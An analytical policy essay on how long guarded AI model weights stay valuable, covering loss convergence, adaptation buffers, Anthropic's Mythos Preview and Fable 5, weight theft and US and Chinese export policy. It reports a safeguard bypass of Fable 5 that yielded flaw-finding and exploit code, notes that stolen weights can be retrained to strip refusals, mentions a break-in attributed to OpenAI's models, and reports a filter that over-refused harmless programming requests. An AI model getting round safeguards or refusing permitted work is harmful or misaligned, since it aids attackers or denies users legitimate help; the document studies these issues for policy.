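With the growth rates in the MIT model, each year's drop in the frontier developer's loss should be about a third smaller than the previous year's. But the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show the decline speeding up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February as it had before, and Anthropic's rate of decline roughly doubled after April.

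This counts against the assumption of steady growth, but it doesn't refute convergence. One explanation is the backlog of research that gw pointed to. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. More importantly, the MIT claim is about the gap between rich and poor developers, and nobody has published a comparable curve for a developer with a fixed budget. If the new methods spread, the poor developer's loss will also start to fall faster.

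Anthropic's 2026 models seem to owe much of their advance to methods and data, some of which the company keeps secret. This fits poorly with the argument, which assumes that better methods are available to everyone and that the leader's only advantage is money. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy could greatly slow convergence, but argue that it would still happen eventually as long as some progress is shared. That may be too late to matter for a control that works for a few months or years.

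Loss may also be the wrong thing to compare, since o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning, one of the exceptions the MIT group named. Two developers could therefore converge in loss while the capability gap between their finished models grew.

The short lags of Chinese companies are not good evidence for convergence either, because Moonshot and Z.ai are large companies that can raise their spending. A developer with a fixed budget would do much worse. A better test would follow models of a fixed small size. Models with seven billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023 by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, and the formula predicts that their gap will be widest around 2027. If the gap in loss is still growing several years after that, either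 the formula or the growth rates used in it are wrong. A narrowing gap would support the formula, but only for measures that have a limit.

### Why a lag in months is not a lag in capability

A lag of six months means the follower's model is about as good as the leader's was six months ago. How much better the leader's model is today depends on how fast the leader has improved since. In the MIT group's fixed-budget example, the poor developer is about 4.8 years behind after ten years and falls further behind every year, even as the gap in loss closes.

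Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of frontier models began rising 90% faster in April 2024. From then until November 2025 it rose from 127.3 to 154.0, or about 17 points a year. At that pace a six-month lag amounts to about eight points, up from four or five at the earlier pace. A follower that cut its lag from eight months to six over the same period would have gone from about six points behind to about eight.

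Time horizons show a similar change. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on its later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. At the original rate, the models of a developer with a six-month lead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its follower's models could, compared with about 3.3 times as long at the faster rate.

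How much a lead in time is worth depends on the ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A six-month lead in programming may therefore be worth much more than it was in 2023, but the same may not be true in biology.

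It is also unclear whether the frontier has sped up again since 2024. The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, that it has not. In this account, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was later to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Anthropic then took the lead, which made the two changes look like successive accelerations of the whole field, but the frontier isn't moving at four times its old speed. If that is right, the frontier advances about twice as far in six months as it did before 2024, and a company that adopts the same method later can get the same boost, so part of a leader's extra margin may be temporary.

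Faster progress makes each month of exclusive use gained through weight controls more valuable against a military or commercial rival. But it does not delay when a group that wants help with a weapon can download a good enough model.

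## What the time gained is worth

The fifth premise of the expiry argument is that the time gained before rivals reach a capability is worth little. How much that time is worth depends on what other people do with it. Suppose a new model makes it easy to break into a common type of banking software, and the banks need eight months to repair it. If the model's weights leak after two months, criminals can attack for six months before the repairs are ready. If guarding the weights delays the criminals until month six, they can attack for only two months, so the control prevents four months of attacks. Delaying them until month eight would prevent all six months of attacks, and a further year of delay would add no benefit.

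The value of a delay is the harm that defenders prevent by finishing protective work before rivals have comparable models. If banks never start repairing their systems, for example, criminals will do much the same damage a few months later. Military competition is an exception, because every month ahead counts even if no protective work is finished.

### One model and a standing duty

A duty to guard one named model stops being useful once rivals can afford to train an equivalent. If the duty instead covers every new model as the developer finishes it, rivals can only ever match an older one.

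These delays don't accumulate. If a leader finishes six models in three years and each has a shelf life of six months, rivals get every capability six months late, not three years late.

Delaying rivals by six months on every model can be enough for a state that only wants to stay ahead. It is enough against misuse only if defenders can keep pace with the models. Suppose the leader finishes a model every four months, rivals match each one six months later, and a single team of defenders needs five months to deal with what each model makes possible. If the team handles one model at a time, rivals will match the third model a month before the team is ready for it, and the gap will grow by a month with each model after that.

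| Model | Leader finishes it | Defences are ready | Rivals have an equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
| Second | Month 4 | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| Third | Month 8 | Month 15 | Month 14 |
| Fourth | Month 12 | Month 20 | Month 18 |

The team can finish five months of work within a six-month delay, but it still misses the third deadline and falls another month behind with every model after that. Doubling the delay to 12 months would only move the first missed deadline from the third model to the ninth. The defenders need a second team, or a defence that works against several generations of attack.

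Other defences are one-off projects that take years, such as replacing the control systems of a power grid. For these, a standing duty helps no more than a single six-month delay, because the capability that threatens the grid arrives only once.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, calls this kind of delay an adaptation buffer. She accepts that advanced models could help terrorists carry out attacks that kill thousands, and that some would try. But she disputes that governments must therefore indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

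Toner's argument depends on what a policy is meant to achieve. To follow the most advanced models, a government can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But if it wants to deny everyone a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, it has to watch more and more people as the capability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective as they spread from enrichment plants to anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

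The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when it is widely available. Governments can lengthen it by slowing the spread of models, as weight controls can do, or by forecasting capabilities earlier. A forecast that comes six months sooner adds as much time as six more months of shelf life, and that added time isn't lost if the weights are stolen.

During the buffer, Toner would have governments help operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner presents these as a non-expert's sketches. Many don't require access to the guarded model, so defenders can start before it exists.

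*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is a broader precedent for this idea. It urged governments to reduce the harm expected from a capability at any given level of spread, because restricting the spread gets harder as more developers appear and also blocks useful applications. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium.

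Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Several dangerous capabilities could arrive at once, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case, the buffer would end before anyone knew it had begun. The argument also doesn't cover the danger of people losing control of AI systems, because society has little experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself.

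Some readers of the Toner essay objected to the approach itself. One asked why governments shouldn't slow the development of new models if they can coordinate at all. Slowing development would also give defenders more time, and governments could still guard weights. Another reader called the buffers unjust. That complaint has some merit, because whoever gets early access can repair their own systems while everyone else waits.

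The two sides disagree less than they seem to. When Toner presses people who advocate nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two and time for defenders to prepare, which amounts to an adaptation buffer.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview gave defenders a buffer with known dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and the defenders who may use it |
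| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 22 May | Anthropic publishes its first counts of flaws found and fixed |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back its weights |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| 29 September | Anthropic says similarly capable models have arrived |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access to vetted security professionals |

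Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It had already used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The FFmpeg flaw was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to a total of roughly 200 organisations.

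OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after the announcement. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, noted on 30 April that UK AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws, and that anyone could already use it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company, though the network had no active defences. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from the user.

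Anthropic's exclusive ability to find flaws lasted about two weeks at most. But GPT-5.5's weights were closed, so OpenAI could still block dangerous requests. Defenders could keep their head start until such safeguards failed or someone published the weights of a comparable model.

Z.ai did that in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. Counting from 7 April, the buffer had lasted about 20 weeks. It was somewhat longer for the partners who had been using Mythos Preview for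 several weeks before the announcement. It was also longer if GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Mythos Preview, as Barry's comparison suggests.

Anthropic had withheld both the model's weights and access to the model. A control on weights alone would have let the company sell access to everyone through an API, and attackers would have needed only to get past its safeguards. In May, Anthropic said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for such a model. The case therefore shows what a delay can achieve when a developer restricts both weights and access, and a control on weights alone might have achieved less.

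### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic said in a progress report of 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

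Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published these figures:

| Open-source flaws, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be genuine | 1,587 |
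| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and the reported flaws were a small part of what the scan had found. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most reports were recent and the industry normally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Its count probably also missed some unannounced patches. But it acknowledged that patching was a bottleneck, since a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

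Based on the share of findings that checkers had confirmed, Anthropic expected the scan to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 75. Even if they had made all those patches in the six weeks after the announcement, fixing every expected flaw at that pace would take about six years.

This backlog is evidence against premise 5. Another month without a public equivalent would have let maintainers fix more flaws before attackers could search for them cheaply. For a flaw that Anthropic reported in June, maintainers had less than the customary 90 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

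The backlog also shows that defenders may gain more from faster repairs than from a longer delay. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Some of the credits could pay for writing patches, but not for a maintainer to check them. Companies that control their own code can patch it much faster. Customers of another Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Much of the repair work therefore didn't need the guarded model, though the delay still mattered to the people doing it.

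A patch protects nobody until users install it, and publishing it can show an attacker where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) call the time between publication and installation the patch gap. GLM-5.3 exploited this gap in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment but failed against Google's Chrome browser after a similar research effort. Both browsers now ship updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. They recommend that developers keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship, so that defenders lose less of the time they have gained.

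It is hard to know how much harm the 20 weeks prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, revisits his own earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert had seen little public evidence of change and expected attacks to rise faster rather than jump suddenly. A wave of critical software flaws that people called Black October followed. By the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make.

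A quiet September is consistent with Lambert's view that people had exaggerated the danger. It would also be expected if defenders had used their head start well, or if criminals needed a few weeks to learn to use the new model. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the weights had come out in April. If Lambert is right that the risk rises gradually, the delay prevented some months of additional attacks, a real but much smaller benefit than averting a catastrophe.

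### What a thief gains

The buffer in the Mythos Preview case would have ended at once if somebody had stolen the weights. Much of the case for guarding against such theft goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and defined five levels of security. They also estimated which attackers could carry out each type of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

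The expiry argument implies that a thief gains only what patience would have brought anyway. That leaves out several advantages.

A thief has the capability as soon as the copy is complete, instead of waiting a year or more to start training. The thief may also get a model that its developer hasn't released.

Stealing the weights also saves the cost of training and research. The run of 10^26 operations described earlier takes about 28 million chip-hours at full speed, which costs $56 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A rival that trains its own model has to pay for a run like this, plus experiments and failed runs, even if it already knows most of the methods.

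A thief can train stolen weights further to remove the model's refusals or adapt it to a new subject. The thief can also use the model to train a smaller one without the limits that an API provider sets. These uses of stolen weights matter more as developers get better at stopping distillation. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies, and that this strengthens the case for stopping them from stealing weights instead.

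The newest advantage is that a stolen model can help the thief do AI research. When RAND's report came out in 2024, a stolen model let a rival match the leader for a while but did little to help it build the next model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, AI models were writing 80% of Anthropic's code and a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, but METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast, which suggests a substantial effect.

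If a stolen model doubled the speed at which a rival's own methods improved, and the rival relied on those methods alone, a 12-month wait for the next model would shrink to six months. A single theft could then shorten the time the rival needs to match models that the leader has not yet trained. Defenders of the expiry argument have no good answer to this, because theft gives the rival a research tool earlier than waiting would, while it can still change the race.

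Hardware limits how much a thief can do with the file. A model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token needs about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10^12, to generate one token. The group with 116 chips from the earlier example could generate about 58,000 tokens a second at the chips' full rated speed. At a more realistic tenth of that speed, and with each copy of the model generating 50 tokens a second, the group could run about 116 copies at once. A laboratory with 10,000 such chips could run 10,000 copies.

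A hundred copies are plenty for attacking one company or helping with one weapon, but far too few to supply an army or an economy. A rival that used them for AI research would also need chips to run the resulting experiments. The hardware limit therefore offers little protection against criminals who have stolen a model, more against poorer states, and hardly any against a large laboratory that already has a cluster but lacks the leader's methods.

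### What security costs

Protecting weights takes money and skilled people, and can slow research, though less than protecting every training method would. Security can also shut out people who would have used a model well. Before June 2026, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws. A small hospital or an unpaid maintainer had to hope that one of them would find the flaws in its software. Governments can narrow access further. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models.

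The clearest recent example of a developer accepting such costs is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026. The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff out of the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular security incident prompted the decision.

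Amodei (2026) had explained the reasoning two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, because developers could have learned little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he says, the models had become a rich source of evidence, so another year or two before they reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. This is premise 5 applied to safety research, since extra time became valuable once there was useful work to do in it.

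The time in that argument comes from slowing development, which guarding weights doesn't do. But a developer whose rivals can steal its newest model has no lead to give up by slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Amodei also calls six weeks a very substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

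A rough calculation shows when such a delay is worthwhile. Six weeks is 23% of a six-month lead over a rival. If the rival could erase that lead by stealing the new model, a delay that only improved security would have to lower the chance of theft by at least 23 percentage points to be worthwhile. With a 12-month lead, about 12 points would be enough. If the better security also protected the next three models, the six-month case would need a reduction of only about six points for each model. The delay is therefore much easier to justify as part of an ongoing duty to secure models than as protection for one model. The calculation ignores any benefit to alignment from the six weeks and any ground Anthropic may lose to American competitors who didn't wait.

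The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it appears. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Dearnaley pointed out in a separate comment that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including transferring researchers. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares jumped on the news.

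## Which states and firms gain from weight controls

Guarding a model's weights can give defenders time, but it can also give a company a market or a government a lead over its rivals. Critics charge that weight controls mostly shift advantage between parties and add little safety. How far they are right depends on how long it takes for an equivalent model to appear. If criminals can already download one, guarding the original protects nobody from them, and the people who relied on the original still lose something. A control may prevent a lot of harm if no equivalent appears for years, but it also gives the owner and its government much more power over everyone else.

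### What each party pays and gets

Suppose the leading state forbids its companies to publish their best weights or send them abroad, but lets them sell access through an API. The shelf life of those weights determines whether a foreign developer publishes an equivalent within months or nobody does so for several years.

| Party | Short shelf life | Long shelf life |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | A few months' lead, at the cost of some foreign sales and trust | A large military and commercial lead, and allies who resent needing its permission |
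| Rival state with its own compute | A few months' delay, but a chance to win the leader's foreign customers | A serious disadvantage, and a strong reason to steal the weights |
| State without compute | A wait, then dependence on whoever publishes | Access only on the leader's terms, but fewer criminals with the capability |
| Closed laboratory | Security costs, and little relief from competition | Security costs, and years with few competitors |
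| Open-weight developer | Loss of users to foreign open models | Loss of its business, unless it can sell access instead |
| Firm that builds on models | A switch to foreign weights | Fewer suppliers and higher prices, but fewer capable attackers |

Closed laboratories lose the least from weight controls because their customers send prompts and never receive the weights. Most sales can continue, though a laboratory can no longer put copies in any foreign data centre it likes. A ban on publishing weights does not restrict a company that publishes none, and it stops domestic competitors from giving away a similar product. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but warned that restricting access to open models may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

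Even a temporary ban seriously harms an open-weight developer. If a published model attracts users for six months before a better one replaces it, a three-month delay in releasing the weights removes half of that time, compared with about 8% if the model stayed useful for three years.

Firms that build on models want low prices and control over their own systems. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen and that a coding model from Anysphere is based on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen to its own standards and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure, which it couldn't do with a model available only through an API. An American ban on publishing American weights would leave all three arrangements in place and remove some alternatives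 to them.

The critics' case is therefore strongest when shelf lives are short. The control then shifts less advantage overall than it would with a long shelf life, but it provides hardly any protection against misuse.

### The June 2026 directive

The United States tested a control on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted defenders. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, calls to Washington about this finding directly preceded the government's order.

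The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

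Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could already do what Fable 5 had done under the reported bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model tested could write the same exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

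On 26 June a second letter allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed (Bove 2026, *Fortune*). Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. It had also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable future models.

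Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the order gave OpenAI an advantage and that it did little for security because GPT-5.5 offered the same broad capability. His security claim is convincing for the bypass that Amazon reported, but not for the models as a whole. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. A broader bypass of Fable 5 might have given those abilities to anyone with an account, and GPT-5.5 did not fully match them.

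The second claim is plausible because Anthropic's customers could move to GPT-5.5 the same evening, but Cody gives no figures for how many did. The advantage may not have lasted long, because on 26 June OpenAI released its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

When equivalent models exist, controlling one firm's model mainly moves its customers to those models. The order did lead to a better filter and promises of cooperation, but the government got these because it could shut down a valuable product, which gave it more bargaining power than guarding a weights file would have.

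The episode is much weaker evidence about weight controls, because it concerned access as well as weights. The restriction on access caused the worldwide shutdown, and a control on weights alone would have let nearly every foreign customer carry on as before. Nineteen days was also far too short for a rival to train an equivalent model, so the case doesn't show whether guarded weights lose their value over time.

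Like the order, a control on weights alone could keep some of a laboratory's best technical staff from working on its most capable model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many of them are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. The others would need a licence or an exemption to work with the weights, and a laboratory might not be able to get one quickly.

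### Whether hosted access is an export

American export law covers both sending an item abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreigner. The June letter treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as a release of that model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch, because a user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country.

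Commerce's past opinions suggest the opposite. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes one from 2014, in which Commerce found no export of software when customers used a hosted program without downloading it. Mayer Brown mentions similar opinions from 2009 and 2011, and notes that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access. The sponsors would have little need for the bill if the department already had that authority.

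Distillation gives Commerce a better argument. If a rival can train a nearly equivalent model on the original model's answers, selling access gives the rival part of what the weights would. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. This is a good argument about what the existing rules mean, but it is less reassuring as policy, because the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers.

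An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, a week before Commerce lifted it. The law is clearer on the weights themselves. The Harvard essay accepts that giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release of technology. A government can therefore rely on existing export law more safely to restrict weights than to restrict use.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

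A month after the June order restricted an American model, the argument in Washington was about Chinese models, which American firms were downloading because they were cheap and nearly as good. One proposal was to put their developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

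Four days after Kimi K3 launched, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models, which could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, of covert, large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Uren doubts that distillation explains everything and quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who thought it couldn't account for Kimi K3's performance. Ball's remark is more credible because his employer would gain if Washington punished Moonshot.

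Putting a company on the Entity List may also do little to stop people using models it has already published. Z.ai is on the list, but Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face had first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker.

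On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accepted that nobody can recall published weights, but argued that open models lower prices, free customers from depending on one supplier and give defenders the same tools as attackers. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for its unlawful use.

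Many of the signatories had money at stake:

- Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, put its investment in Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer, at about $800 million.
- Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers on which customers can run open models.
- DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and SpaceX bought Anysphere, whose coding model is built on it.
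- Meta and Reflection AI publish open-weight models of their own.

OpenAI also signed, although it earns its money mainly from closed models. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as sharing a position. It cited David Sacks, an administration adviser, among critics who feared that safety rules would entrench the largest firms.

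Anthropic didn't sign. In a post it published a few days later, Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been the goal.

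Amodei instead wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would also slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so the company gains commercially from its own proposals as well as from the ban it rejects. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument against the ban wrong. A ban on use by American firms would raise their costs and help closed laboratories, but it wouldn't improve safety because criminals could still get the weights.

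Amodei and the signatories disagree more seriously about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The Hugging Face investigation supports the letter. But the House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These two hacking incidents can't settle the question for biology, where Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage because capable models might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to organise.

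By late November the Trump administration still hadn't banned Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the White House's framework for testing new models expressly did not restrict open models after their release. Congress was considering bills to keep Chinese models, and in some cases software built on them, out of federal agencies and the military. The administration was discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which AsiaOne describes as a way to discourage that use without angering industry or Beijing.

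Measures aimed at how Chinese companies train may matter more. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only if they target the right chokepoints. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, says that better defences against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. If so, controls on chips and access are keeping American weights valuable for longer, which benefits OpenAI and Anthropic without any new duty to guard those weights.

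### Beijing's choice

China could lengthen shelf lives even more by keeping its own weights at home. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times, says that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, both closed and more open ones. Officials also discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. The limits might apply only to future models, and it wasn't clear whether they would take effect. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, says the controls under consideration also cover training data and chip designs.

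Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing had not decided whether to restrict these models. It could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 and evidently didn't regard it as an unacceptable risk. Publishing models brings Chinese companies attention, talent and investment, and may bring customers to China's cloud services. It also suits companies with few chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. But Chinese officials also have to weigh the risk that someone will use a published model to attack China.

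American closed laboratories would be among the main winners from a Chinese ban on publishing model weights. They would face less competition from free models, and their own models would stay exclusive for longer. The ban would also have some safety benefit, because criminals would have to wait for another developer to publish. The largest losers would be people in countries that train no comparable models.

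### States without compute

A state with little compute can run a published model years before it could train an equivalent. A ban on publication therefore takes more away from that state than from one that can train its own.

If the leader offers only API access, the poorer state depends on a foreign company and that company's government. Such access can disappear within hours, even for allies, as it did in June 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such restrictions push other countries towards Chinese open models. They note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as free of borders, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later. Training a model takes longer than that, so the order can have affected only when these models were released and how they were marketed. But their other example, Singapore's national model,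 also builds on Qwen and reflects a longer-term choice.

Restricting American weights may therefore change whom these countries depend on without making them independent. Nobody else can switch off a model that a country has downloaded, so this dependence is safer than renting access. But these countries still need new models to keep up with the frontier. If Beijing stopped the publication of Chinese weights, they would be left with ageing models and would have to accept American or Chinese terms to get anything better.

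The House Homeland Security Committee fears the same dependence for the United States. It compares Chinese models to Huawei network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Some newer licences for Chinese models already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

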